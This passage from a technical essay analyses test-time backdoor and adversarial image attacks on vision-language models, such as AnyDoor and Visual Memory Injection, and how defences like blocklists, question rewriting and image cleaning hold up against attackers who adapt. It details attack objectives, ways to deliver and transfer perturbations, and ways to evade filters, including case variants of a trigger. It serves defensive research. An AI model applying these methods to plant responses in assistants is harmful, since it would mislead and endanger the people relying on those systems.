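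This shortcut seems unlikely to produce a trigger by itself. In these attacks the encoder receives only the picture, so its output is the same whether or not the question contains SUDO. Any difference between the answers has to arise later, when the language model combines the image vectors with the words. An attacker could first search for image vectors that lead to different answers with and without SUDO, then use the encoder to find pixels that produce those vectors. But the search has to go through the language model, which is the compute-heavy step the shortcut was meant to avoid, and there may be no small pixel change that produces the vectors it finds. For now, encoder-only attacks are evidence that disturbing a model is taking less compute, but they are only indirect evidence about how much compute a new trigger requires.

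### Disturbing an answer and planting one

The attack in *VisInject* runs quickly but rarely produces the target phrase. The experiment covered seven target phrases, three groups of models and seven photographs or screenshots. It produced 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to the clean picture and one to the perturbed picture. The perturbation noticeably changed the wording in 66.4 per cent of pairs, but content related to the target phrase appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756 per cent), and the phrase itself appeared in two (0.030 per cent).

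In one of those successes, Qwen2.5-VL received a screenshot of Python code with a request to extract all the text. It described a web browser instead and wrote out the attacker's web address. In other cases, the models usually produced something loosely related to the target phrase. When the phrase was a request for a card number, a model shown a shipping bill invented fields for an account number and a bank. Results depended on the choice of phrase, as they did in AnyDoor's random pairs. The web address and an advertising slogan each left some trace in 1.6 per cent of pairs, and an instruction to ignore previous instructions left none.

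These figures probably don't apply directly to AnyDoor. If they did, changing the trigger would be quick but pointless, because the new pattern would hardly ever produce the new response. In *VisInject*, the 7-to-19-minute optimisation produces an image that doesn't look like a photograph, so a second stage converts it into faint noise that the attacker can add to one. That stage uses AnyAttack, a ready-made network that wasn't trained to carry exact wording, so much of the target phrase may be lost. AnyDoor has no such step, because it directly optimises the pattern that it adds to the pictures. Its success rates also count only exact matches, so answers that are merely strange can't inflate them.

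A general-purpose converter, which can put a perturbation on any new photograph in seconds, here preserved the disturbance but lost nearly all of the message. An attacker who wants a particular sentence may therefore have to pay for the full optimisation.

Having a model's weights didn't guarantee that an attacker could even disturb its answers. BLIP-2 was one of the models used to compute every image, yet its answers showed no measurable change in any of 2,205 pairs. *VisInject* offers three possible reasons. The converter may have removed the part of the signal aimed at BLIP-2. Shrinking the picture for BLIP-2 and compressing it into 32 vectors may have destroyed the fine detail. Or the other models' gradients may have dominated the optimisation. *VisInject* didn't test BLIP-2 on the unconverted images, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

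### When the attacker can't see the model

If an assistant is built on an open model, an attacker needs little more than a download to get access. That may be enough even if the operator has fine-tuned the model, since Schlarmann and Hein's perturbed images kept working on fine-tuned variants. Against a closed model, an attacker who doesn't use a surrogate can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs, as Zhang, Bai and Huang explain in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). These queries have to go through the provider's service, so they risk exposing the attack.

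A surrogate avoids that risk, but a pattern computed on one often fails to transfer to the closed model because it depends on the surrogate's quirks. Models with different architectures and training data rely on different visual features. Zhang and colleagues consider universal perturbations more prone to this problem than perturbations made for one picture, which can use that picture's own details. They steer each step partly by the previous gradient and partly by gradients estimated a few steps ahead, so that the search is less likely to settle on something peculiar to the surrogate. Their perturbations are meant to disturb the model by breaking the match between pictures and text, and they don't plant a response.

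The tests of TarVRoM-Attack compared universal patterns with single-picture ones. FOA-Attack, which computes a pattern for one picture, succeeded against GPT-4o 93.0 per cent of the time on the pictures for which its patterns were computed, but only 3.3 per cent of the time when the same patterns were applied to other photographs. On new photographs, TarVRoM-Attack's universal patterns succeeded 61.7 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 56.7 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and only 15.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who posts a handful of pictures can compute a separate pattern for each, but has to recompute all of them when the phrase changes. An attacker who puts a film over a lens has to use a universal pattern, with its lower success rate.

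Single-picture attacks still work on newer closed models, so keeping a commercial model's weights secret does not guarantee that it is safe from them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7 per cent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures for each. On GPT-5.6 Luna the rate was 55.7 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for the better of two strong earlier attacks.

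These percentages depend heavily on how similar two captions must be for an attack to count as a success. In the tests of TarVRoM-Attack, where the pass mark was 0.3, an older single-picture method called M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 91.2 per cent of the time. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that the same attack on the same model succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time with a pass mark of 0.8, and 6.4 per cent with 0.9. The average similarity was almost identical in the two sets of tests, at 0.53 and 0.54, so nearly all of the difference came from the pass mark.

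Newer attacks do better at the strict settings, but their success rates remain low on newer models. At a pass mark of 0.8, the method proposed in that May 2026 paper reached 54.3 per cent on GPT-4o, but 17.7 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 30.7 per cent on Claude 4.7. At 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 3.8 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 12.1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6.

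Even a similarity of 0.9 means only that two captions describe nearly the same thing. That might be enough for an attacker who wants the model to recommend a product, but not for a command, in which every character has to be correct.

The closed-model attacks above change what the model takes the picture to show, whatever the user asks. For a test-time backdoor to transfer, the surrogate and the closed model would also have to react in the same way to a pattern combined with a phrase, and react normally to the pattern without the phrase. That seems much less likely than the two models agreeing about what a picture shows, so the transfer rates for captions are probably higher than the rates for triggers would be.

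*VisInject* reports one attempt to transfer a planted phrase to a closed model, and it failed. When given the code screenshot that had worked on Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o mentioned the distortion in the image and read the Python correctly, but left out the planted web address. This was a single manual test with no saved transcript, so it is weak evidence about other images or models.

An attacker working through a surrogate also cannot test a replacement privately on the target model, and must either try candidates on the live service or deliver one untested. An operator who keeps the model secret or changes it often makes replacement harder, because a surrogate that worked for the first phrase may not work for the next.

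### Getting the new pattern to the model

Delivering the attack as a digital image takes almost no effort. The attacker adds a finished universal pattern to a photograph's pixels, or overwrites the photograph's edge if the pattern is a border, and can do this to thousands of photographs without further optimisation. Uploading them takes minutes. On a web page the attacker controls, replacing one image file is enough to reach the next agent that takes a screenshot.

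Changing the trigger still presents some difficulties for the attacker. A photo site may close the attacker's account, and getting people to see the new pictures could take longer than computing them did. The attacker can't update copies of the old pictures that people have already downloaded, so those still carry the old phrase. If the patterns are specific to each picture, as Schlarmann and Hein's are, ten new pictures need ten runs of 2,000 steps.

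A film on a lens is harder to change. Lu and colleagues mention the difficulty of finding the right moment to stick a pattern on a robot's camera, and the attacker faces that difficulty again with every change of phrase. The attacker has to print the new pattern, reach the camera, remove the old film and fit the new one in the right position. The old film has to come off because two stacked films would give the model a mixture of both patterns. The second visit is also likely to be riskier than the first, because operators who have just found a trigger have a reason to check the camera and who has been near it.

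How much this protects the assistant depends on where the camera is. An attacker may get a new opportunity every day if the camera is on a delivery robot on a public pavement, and a cleaner or technician who passes a camera each evening can change a film about as easily as a stranger can upload a photograph. If the camera is in a locked and watched room, the attacker may wait weeks for a chance, so it makes no practical difference whether the new pattern took 100 seconds or three days to compute. The film's optical blur might also spoil the pattern, and the attacker may not be able to test it on the real lens first.

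## Why blocking the discovered phrase is not enough

An attacker with a new pattern and a new phrase will get past a blocklist that contains only SUDO. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a new pattern, because a different spelling of the old phrase still works.

### Blocking SUDO and its variants

Lu and colleagues also tested variants of SUDO against LLaVA-1.5, again using the six-pixel border.

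| Trigger | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Lowercase "sudo" | 59.5% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| SUDO at a random place in the question | 86.5% | 73.5% | 92.0% |

*Share of 200 test questions that produced the exact target response.*

The lowercase test almost certainly reused the pattern designed for the uppercase word, because the scores for ordinary answers are identical to the default ones on all three datasets. Without any new computation, an attacker could therefore get past a blocklist that matches only capitals by typing "sudo", and would get the planted response to 119 of the 200 VQAv2 questions. The randomly placed trigger probably had its own pattern, because its scores for ordinary answers differ from the default ones.

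A filter that ignores capitals closes this gap, and the operators can also strip out spaces and convert look-alike letters before comparing. It is harder to know which other variants to block. AnyDoor's experiments tested only changes of case on an existing pattern, so they don't show whether "SUD0" or "pseudo" would work. Such variants might work, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words also set off the harmful behaviour in language models with backdoors trained into the weights, and that the trigger's position made little difference. A pattern in the image might behave differently. Operators can find out by running the model on patterned pictures with thousands of variants of the phrase, but if they haven't recovered the pattern, they have to guess.

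A filter that searches the whole question finds SUDO wherever it appears, so the 86.5 per cent result for random placement is less of a problem for the filter than it looks. The result matters more to an attacker who wants to hide a trigger inside a natural sentence. However, random placement also made the attack easier to notice, because ordinary answers differed much more from the originals.

Even a complete list of variants covers only one phrase. Blocking those variants also causes some false alarms, because "sudo" is a common Linux command. A household robot could refuse every question containing "sudo" without anyone noticing, but users of a programming assistant would notice.

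### Filtering strings that look odd

The operators could reject any question containing text that looks out of place. Unlike a blocklist, this might catch a trigger nobody has discovered. It would probably stop the garbled string of symbols that worked on 70.5 per cent of VQAv2 questions, and would probably also stop SUDO in a question about a table. Most of the triggers in AnyDoor's prepared list, such as "cchmod" and "blabla", would look just as strange. A trigger can be longer, as with "TTBA start!", which worked 95.0 per cent of the time on VQAv2, but "TTBA" is still an odd word.

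AnyDoor's results therefore leave open whether the attack works as well with a phrase that no filter would flag. In research on poisoned language models, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from inserted tokens, which can look unnatural, to triggers that blend in with legitimate requests. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) calls these benign triggers, meaning conditions that arise naturally when people use a model. Its examples include everyday words, and requests for an answer of a certain length or in a certain language.

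Such a trigger contains nothing unusual for a filter to detect. But those attackers had poisoned the model's training, and the operators of the camera assistant need to know whether an image alone can have the same effect.

### A topic as the trigger

Blocking one phrase is not enough to stop Visual Memory Injection, Schlarmann and Hein's attack, because its trigger is a topic, such as stock advice. The attacker has to make the picture work in somebody else's conversation without knowing when the topic will come up.

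Let $\tilde{x}$ be the perturbed picture. The attacker chooses an ordinary opening question $t_a$, such as "Where is this place?", and its proper answer $y_a$. The trigger question is $t^*$, the target response is $y^*$, and $c^{(k)}$ is the conversation before turn $k$. The attacker then looks for the picture within the pixel budget that maximises

$$\log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y^* \mid c^{(k)} \oplus t^*, \tilde{x}),$$

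where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The first term is the benign anchoring, which rewards a normal answer at the start of the chat. The second rewards the target response when the topic comes up.

Context cycling changes $k$ during the optimisation. At first, the conversation contains only the opening question and its answer, followed by the trigger question. Every five steps, the attacker adds another ordinary exchange, perhaps about budgeting apps or slow Wi-Fi. When the conversation reaches eight turns, the attacker returns to the shortest version and starts adding exchanges again. The picture therefore has to work after conversations of many lengths.

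Schlarmann and Hein tested these parts separately on Qwen3-VL, using the stock recommendation. Anchoring alone helped only in very short chats. Including a fixed eight-turn conversation in the optimisation made the attack last considerably longer, and cycling worked best, especially late in a chat. In the tests, the model wrote new answers at every turn, and the attack still worked after more than 10,000 tokens of conversation. It also worked with filler questions the attacker had never used, including a connected series about planning a holiday.

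The paraphrase test matters most to anyone designing a filter. Schlarmann and Hein reworded both the opening question and the trigger question in three ways and tested only the rewordings. The success rate fell only slightly. One rewording changed "Which stock should I buy?" to "Which company shares should I invest in?", which a blocklist entry for "stock" would miss.

The attack succeeded about as often on versions of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned for Southeast Asian languages and for medicine as it did on the original. The models also made the planted advice more persuasive. For example, when Qwen2.5-VL recommended the nonexistent "Apple iCar", it invented safety features and an engine.

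The tests show that the trigger can be something an innocent person asks in their own words, though they used 20 pictures for each target and allowed only one picture per conversation. Each perturbation works for only one picture, so the attack doesn't show that a film on a lens could respond to a topic.

An experiment in protecting privacy supports the same conclusion. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) perturb photographs so that a model answers "Unknown" to intrusive questions, such as those about a person's age or a credit card number, but still answers other questions about the picture. They wrote 240 intrusive questions in 24 categories and collected 190 ordinary ones. They optimised the perturbations using 20 per cent of the intrusive questions and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones.

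On BLIP-2, the perturbed pictures produced "Unknown" for 93.0 per cent of the intrusive questions, and the answers to 92.4 per cent of the ordinary ones stayed very close to the originals. The tests included the questions used in the optimisation, but these can't account for the result. Even if every one of them succeeded, the rate on the unseen intrusive questions would still be

$$\frac{93.0 - 20}{80} \approx 91\%.$$

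To make the effect cover a whole category, Bai and colleagues also shift the numerical representation of each intrusive question towards versions on which the perturbation works less well. A small classifier checks that the shifted question still counts as intrusive. Removing the shifts lowered the success rate in their comparison from 80.6 to 65.0 per cent. The main result of 93.0 per cent used a different balance between the two groups of questions. Success also depended on the choice of response, ranging from 35.5 per cent for "metaphor" to 99.0 per cent for "0".

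These perturbations are also specific to each picture and transfer poorly to other models. No experiment here combines a topic trigger with a universal pattern. The combination is plausible, since AnyDoor's universal pattern works with a trigger phrase, but a single pattern would have to work across pictures and respond to a whole topic instead of one phrase.

### Refusing the topic

Once operators learn that questions about stocks trigger the planted response, they could refuse all such questions. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations about pictures each day, and 1 per cent of them turn to stocks. If one picture in 10,000 carries the attack, the assistant would refuse 10,000 people a day to protect one of them. The attacker could then switch to cars, phones or elections, the other three topics Schlarmann and Hein used successfully. An attacker who expects this could choose popular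 topics, so that blocking them gradually shuts down the service.

A less drastic measure is to remove the picture from the context when the question doesn't depend on it, such as a question about shares asked alongside a photograph of a bridge. The picture's pixels then can't influence the answer. Schlarmann and Hein didn't test this, but it should work for any topic unrelated to the picture, including topics the operators haven't discovered. It can't help when the model needs the picture to answer, as when the user asks which of the phones in it to buy. Bai and colleagues' intrusive questions are all about the picture, so an attacker has plenty of triggers of this kind.

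### Rewriting the question

Rewriting also does not require knowing the trigger. If a separate language model rephrases "SUDO, what is on the table?" as "Which objects are on the table?", the trigger disappears and the user still gets an answer.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) combines rewriting with a vote. A language model that isn't given the picture writes five versions of the question and splits each into three simple questions about visible facts. The multimodal model answers all fifteen. For each version, the language model combines the three answers into one, and the final answer is the majority of these five. Rewriting without the picture is sensible, because a perturbation in the picture can't interfere with a model that doesn't receive it.

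The main tests used LLaVA-1.5 and image perturbations of at most 2 on the scale of 255, computed to make the model answer wrongly. On VQAv2, the defence raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under attack from 44.5 to 75.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, at 86.2 per cent before and 87.1 after. With perturbations of up to 8, accuracy under attack was 72 per cent with the defence and 39 without it. Accuracy under attack was about 45 per cent with two older methods, SmoothLLM, which randomly edits characters, and SemanticSmooth, which rewords or summarises the prompt.

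Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the rewriting and optimised over many possible versions of the question. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell only to between 70 and 74 per cent, which counts in the defence's favour. However, it is a little odd that the attack that averaged over both rewording and splitting did less damage than the one that averaged over splitting alone, and a better-tuned attack might do more. In a timing test on the 13-billion-parameter model, the full procedure took 15.5 seconds per picture and the quickest variant took 5.5, compared with 4.5 without the defence.

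All of these attacks try to cause a wrong answer without needing a trigger. Whether rewriting the question stops AnyDoor depends on whether the rewrite keeps the trigger. A rewrite will probably drop a nonsense word at the start of a question, and the model should then answer normally, since the pattern was optimised to preserve normal answers without the trigger. But a malicious user can make the trigger part of the question's meaning, as in "What does the label marked SUDO say?" A faithful rewrite has to keep that word, and the random-placement result suggests that an attacker can compute a pattern for a trigger in the middle of a sentence.

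Against a topic trigger, rewording has little chance of working. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning, and in Schlarmann and Hein's attack the meaning is the trigger. Voting could even make matters worse. If the attack succeeds on each version with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins a vote of five with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

This is about 16 per cent for $p = 0.3$, so the vote helps the defender, but about 99 per cent for $p = 0.9$, where it helps the attacker. The versions aren't really independent, since they share the same picture and topic, but the direction of the effect is the same.

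Splitting the question into simple parts might do better, because fifteen questions about visible objects would seldom involve the trigger topic. Much of the measured benefit seems to come from this step. In a separate comparison on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, paraphrasing and voting alone raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 47.2 to 58.4 per cent, well short of the full procedure's result. But the simple questions can only be about evidence in the picture, and most requests for advice, such as "Which stock should I buy?", can't be split into questions of that kind.

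Rewriting questions is therefore a reasonable defence against triggers that are odd strings, including undiscovered ones, but a weak defence against triggers that are topics. Operators can also change questions to look for signs of an attack.

### Repairs with nothing to repair

The operators may still suspect that the model itself is poisoned and turn to tools designed for poisoned weights, such as trigger reconstruction and unlearning (further training that removes the effect of a trigger).

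*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs triggers in models that answer questions about pictures. It targets backdoors that need both a patch in the picture and a word in the question. For each possible answer, the method searches for words and a change to the picture's internal features that together push a sample of clean questions towards that answer. A small classifier then uses the most successful result to judge whether the model has a backdoor. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.92 at separating poisoned from clean models, while earlier methods that searched only the words or only the picture scored 0.6.

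Sur and colleagues' premise is that the search should ideally succeed only if the model has a backdoor. The test would most likely pass the camera assistant's model, correctly, but the film would still be on the lens. Giving the search more freedom wouldn't help. If it could change pixels as freely as AnyDoor's attacker, it would find working pairs of phrases and patterns in clean models, as AnyDoor does, and the test would flag those models too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) works towards a scanner for language models with public weights, but that scanner also looks for a backdoor in the model.

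Unlearning has the same problem. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes it as widely adopted but notes that existing methods often reduce accuracy on clean inputs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, removed one at a time, and studied the effect on the others. This makes sense for a poisoned model, because an operator who knows one trigger may be able to weaken others hidden in the weights. But a test-time attacker's other triggers are not in the weights. They are on the attacker's computer or have not been computed yet, so unlearning SUDO would not affect them and might make the model worse at its job.

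Removing a known trigger can leave the backdoor in place even when the weights are poisoned. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers after three kinds of repair. In some cases the original trigger worked no more often than random guessing, yet other patterns still produced the attacker's label more than 90 per cent of the time. They explain that poisoned training creates a region in the model's internal representation that many different patterns can reach, so suppressing one pattern doesn't stop the others.

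In tests by Abad and colleagues, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor found working patterns about as often as one designed to exploit it. They also found that the ordinary attack could converge with the backdoor's internal direction. Some of the remaining success may still come from image models' general vulnerability to perturbations, which also exists in clean models and is all that a test-time backdoor relies on.

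### What finding the phrase gains

The phrase is still worth finding and blocking. The operators can use it to reproduce the attack and work out what kind it is. If the planted response disappears when they ask the same SUDO question about a clean picture, the suspicious picture plays a part. The weights could still contain a backdoor, because the backdoors that Sur and colleagues studied need both a patch and a word. To check, the operators can load a fresh copy of the model from a trusted source and give it the suspicious picture with the SUDO question. If the planted response appears again, the attack comes from the picture, and retraining the assistant would waste money.

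Operators can also search their logs for the phrase. In AnyDoor's scenario, anyone who typed SUDO is a suspect. In Schlarmann and Hein's scenario, the people who asked about stocks are the victims, and searching for the planted recommendation is more useful than searching for the topic because it also finds paraphrased questions. The pictures in those conversations may share a source. If the operators kept the pictures, they can compare them and perhaps recover a universal pattern, although keeping users' pictures creates a privacy risk.

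Blocking the phrase also gains time until the attacker delivers a new pattern. The operators might extend this delay by silently removing SUDO and letting the model answer normally, because the attacker would learn from a refusal that the phrase had been found.

### What a lasting defence must do

A blocklist protects the assistant only when a question contains SUDO. An attacker can get around it with one other trigger and a matching target response and perturbation. A defence that still works after the attacker changes the trigger must therefore cover every trigger, every target response and every perturbation within the budget.

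Let $D(x,t)$ be the answer of the whole system, defences included, to prompt $t$ about picture $x$. Let $B$ be the set of perturbations the budget allows, and $T(t)$ the prompt with a trigger added. The system should never give the target response $y^*$:

$$D(x+\delta,\, T(t)) \neq y^* \quad \text{for every } T,\ y^* \text{ and } \delta \in B.$$

Taken literally, nothing can satisfy this, because whatever the system says is a possible $y^*$. The condition has to leave out answers with the same meaning as the one the system would have given for the clean picture. A prompt with a trigger is also just another prompt, so "every trigger" is covered by "every prompt". What remains is

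$$D(x+\delta,\, t) \simeq D(x,\, t) \quad \text{for every } x,\ t \text{ and } \delta \in B,$$

where $\simeq$ means that the two answers agree in substance. The trigger and the target response have dropped out of the formula, so the defender doesn't need to know either of them. Rewriting meets the condition for some prompts and fails for others, while subtracting a known pattern deals with a single $\delta$.

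The system's answers about clean pictures must stay useful, because otherwise a system that refused every question would meet the requirement. A looser version lets the system raise an alarm instead of answering when the picture carries a perturbation, so a detector can meet it. Operators who mainly fear dangerous actions can use a weaker version, which requires only that no perturbation in $B$ makes the system carry out a forbidden command, even if some perturbations can still make the assistant rude.

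The choice of $B$ matters because a defence that holds for changes of up to 8 out of 255 may not hold for a border whose pixels can take any colour. The words "for every" matter just as much, because the attacker chooses the trigger. If a defence stops 99 phrases in 100, an attacker who can test phrases on a private copy needs about 100 tries on average to find one that works.

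## Cleaning the image, and testing against an attacker who adapts

The operators of the camera assistant could slightly alter every frame before it reaches the model, to try to disrupt whatever pattern the film adds. They wouldn't need to know the phrase, the target response or the pattern, so a cleaning step that stopped SUDO should also stop the next phrase. Jain and colleagues note that such preprocessing is lightweight and requires no retraining, but typically gives only partial protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

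### What cleaning does to a pattern

Cropping and resizing move the pattern. An encoder such as CLIP's cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, so a pattern optimised for one alignment with those squares may lose its effect when it shifts by a few pixels. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels. The model's answers usually get only slightly worse, though cropping can cut off an object at the edge and shrinking may make small print unreadable.

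A crop can work far better against AnyDoor's border. Trimming six pixels from each side of a 336-pixel picture removes the entire default border while losing 7.0 per cent of the picture's area. An attacker who knew about the crop would have to widen the border, move it inwards or spread the pattern over the whole image, where AnyDoor was less effective.

Added noise changes every colour value by a random amount. It can disrupt a pattern that depends on exact values, but it also obscures fine detail in the scene. JPEG compression alters the picture more selectively. It describes each small block as a mixture of frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, and rounds the values for fine texture most coarsely. This may remove a pattern made of fine texture but mostly preserves one made of broad shading.

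Diffusion-based restoration uses a model that has learned to turn noise into natural-looking pictures. The cleaner adds enough noise to bury the pattern, and the model then removes the noise step by step. More noise buries stronger patterns, but it also buries more of the scene, which the model has to fill in. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a common version, DiffPure, at two strengths. DiffPure lowered the success of every attack, but the stronger setting came close to generating a new image. If the assistant has to read a medicine label, the regenerated label could be legible but contain the wrong information.

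### AnyDoor's tests

Lu and colleagues put pictures carrying the six-pixel border through two kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% / 45.1 | 95.0% / 41.4 | 95.5% / 46.6 |
| Cropping, resizing and rescaling | 90.5% / 38.7 | 90.5% / 38.7 | 95.5% / 46.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.0% / 43.2 | 85.5% / 38.6 | 45.5% / 56.3 |

*Each cell gives exact matches with the trigger, then BLEU@4 without it.*

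Cropping and resizing barely weakened the attack. The crop can't have removed the whole border, because the target sentence would then have disappeared too. These results concern a mild crop and don't rule out the six-pixel trim. The VQAv2 and SVIT entries in that row are identical in both figures, which may be a misprint, so the DALL-E result is safer to rely on.

Noise reduced the attack's success rate from 89.5 to 74.0 per cent on VQAv2, a fall too large to attribute to chance with 200 questions, and by more than half on the DALL-E set. Ordinary answers on the DALL-E set also moved closer to the originals, as one would expect if the noise was disabling the pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are more sensitive to noise. Success fell even though AnyDoor already uses noisy copies of each picture when optimising the pattern.

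How much a 45.5 per cent success rate helps depends on who says the phrase. In Schlarmann and Hein's scenario, the victim may ask about stocks only once, so the noise would spare more than half of the victims. A malicious user standing in front of the camera can simply ask again. If the assistant draws fresh noise each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

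$$1-(1-0.455)^3 \approx 84\%.$$

Attempts on the same scene probably aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower.

The table can't show how much the cleaning itself worsens the model's answers, because every altered picture also carried the border. Measuring that would require comparing answers about clean pictures with and without the noise.

### Newer attacks against the same cleaners

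By 2026, attackers had learned to avoid fine texture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* describes an attack that weakens the fine-detail part of the gradient at each step, which pushes the perturbation towards broad shading. Cleaning was applied only during evaluation. The attack succeeded on Claude more often than M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack tested, by 9.3 points after JPEG compression and 16.0 points after a crop to 90 per cent of the width.

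*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* gives a similar explanation and result. Its attack is designed to change large-scale structure in the image. After JPEG compression, it succeeded 70.1 per cent of the time on average across four open models, compared with 58.2 per cent for M-Attack-V2.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* has the widest comparison, covering six cleaners and six commercial models, with 100 pairs of source and target pictures for each model. The cleaners included JPEG, a median filter, a reduction to 4 bits per colour, and DISCO, a trained cleaning network.

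| Attack | After JPEG compression | After DISCO |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 55.7% | 29.7% |
| MPCAttack | 64.0% | 38.2% |
| IAU-FOA, the newest | 80.3% | 58.7% |

*Average success across six commercial models.*

DISCO, the trained cleaner, was much more effective than JPEG, yet the newest attack got past it more often than M-Attack-V2 got past JPEG. An operator who chose DISCO because the older attack succeeded only 29.7 per cent of the time would have faced a more successful attack within months. However, these are single-picture attacks without a trigger, and a universal pattern with a trigger may be easier to disrupt.

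The 2026 evidence on universal patterns is more limited. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) tests a universal pattern on LLaVA after JPEG compression, random transformations and diffusion restoration. It reports that the pattern held up better than the comparison attacks, but it gives the results only as a chart and states the pixel limit as 8 out of 255 in one place and 16 in another. The attack also changes the numerical representation of the prompt, which image cleaning can't alter. In a test without cleaning, removing the prompt change lowered the similarity between the model's output and the target from 0.872 to 0.693, while clean inputs scored about 0.42. Some of the attack's resistance to cleaning may therefore come from the prompt change.

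*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports a universal perturbation that protects photographs from AI editing and remains highly effective after diffusion-based cleaning. This shows that a single fixed pattern can survive this kind of cleaning. But the perturbation disrupts an image editor, so the result does not show that a pattern can still make a model's answer depend on a phrase after cleaning.

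In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) used universal perturbations to make models answer wrongly when given several pictures at once. Their attack succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time without a defence and about 70 per cent against two defences. Those defences are designed to detect attackers who probe a model with many queries, but Ishmam and colleagues had computed their perturbations on a model they could already access, so the result provides little evidence about cleaning.

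Some cleaning methods help against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. In *Forbid Your Attention* (2026), frequency filtering and random transformations lowered the success of every attack tested.

### Correcting the encoder's output

Operators can also correct the vectors that the encoder produces, instead of changing the pixels. Most of this work uses CLIP as a classifier. CLIP turns a picture into one vector and each candidate phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", into another, then picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

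Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five altered copies of each picture, one flipped and four rotated, and measure how far each copy's vector lies from the original's. For a clean picture these shifts point in scattered directions. For an attacked picture they tend to agree, because every alteration undoes some of the attack. Su and Balogh measure the agreement as

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i,\bar d),$$

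where $d_i$ is the shift for copy $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average shift. If $\tau$ exceeds 0.85, the method uses the average shift to correct the vector; otherwise it leaves the vector alone.

With the defence, CLIP's average accuracy under attack across 13 datasets rose from 0.1 to 80.9 per cent, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 62.6 to 60.2 per cent. Processing 1,000 pictures took 18 seconds, compared with 4 without the defence.

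The first of those figures is suspicious because the defended classifier did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, although an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack, which pushed each vector directly away from the correct label and so revealed what that label was. When they used a targeted attack, which pushes towards a chosen wrong label, accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4 to 35.4 per cent. A test-time backdoor is also a targeted attack, so the lower figure is the better guide to how well the defence would work against one.

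Su and Balogh then attacked their own defence, ATAC, with full knowledge of how it works. On a different set of six datasets, they report that average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 7.2 per cent, though their figures for the individual datasets average slightly higher, at 79.7 and 7.7. Accuracy with TTC, an earlier method that adds a counter-perturbation to the picture, fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. The attack took 0.65 seconds per picture on ATAC and about 0.15 on TTC. Su and Balogh count the longer attack time as an advantage, but an extra half second per picture gives little protection.

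The main tests of other corrections have not included such an attacker. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 views of each picture to find the few directions in which the vectors vary most, then searches within those directions for one shift that makes the classification more confident. On a mid-sized CLIP model, this raised average accuracy under attack from 0.0 to 45.8 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 61.4 to 60.4 per cent. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52.4 points under attack and a loss of 1.1 points on clean pictures, with pixel changes of at most 1 out of 255. In both cases the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this setup as standard for evaluating such defences, and as realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what an operator has added to it.

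That assumption might hold for the first pattern someone puts on the lens, but it is much less safe for the second, because an attacker whose first pattern has stopped working has good reason to find out why.

Even an attacker who doesn't know about the defence can weaken it by making larger changes to the image. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing corrections weaken sharply as attacks get stronger, because their designers fixed the strength of the correction for a narrow range of attacks. It adjusts the strength for each picture instead. AnyDoor's whole-image pattern changes pixel values by up to 32, eight times the limit in the main tests of ATAC and T-VSS, and its border has no such limit. A multimodal model also passes many vectors to the language model, whereas the classifiers here have only one to correct. It is therefore unclear whether feature correction would stop AnyDoor.

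### How the attacker allows for the cleaning

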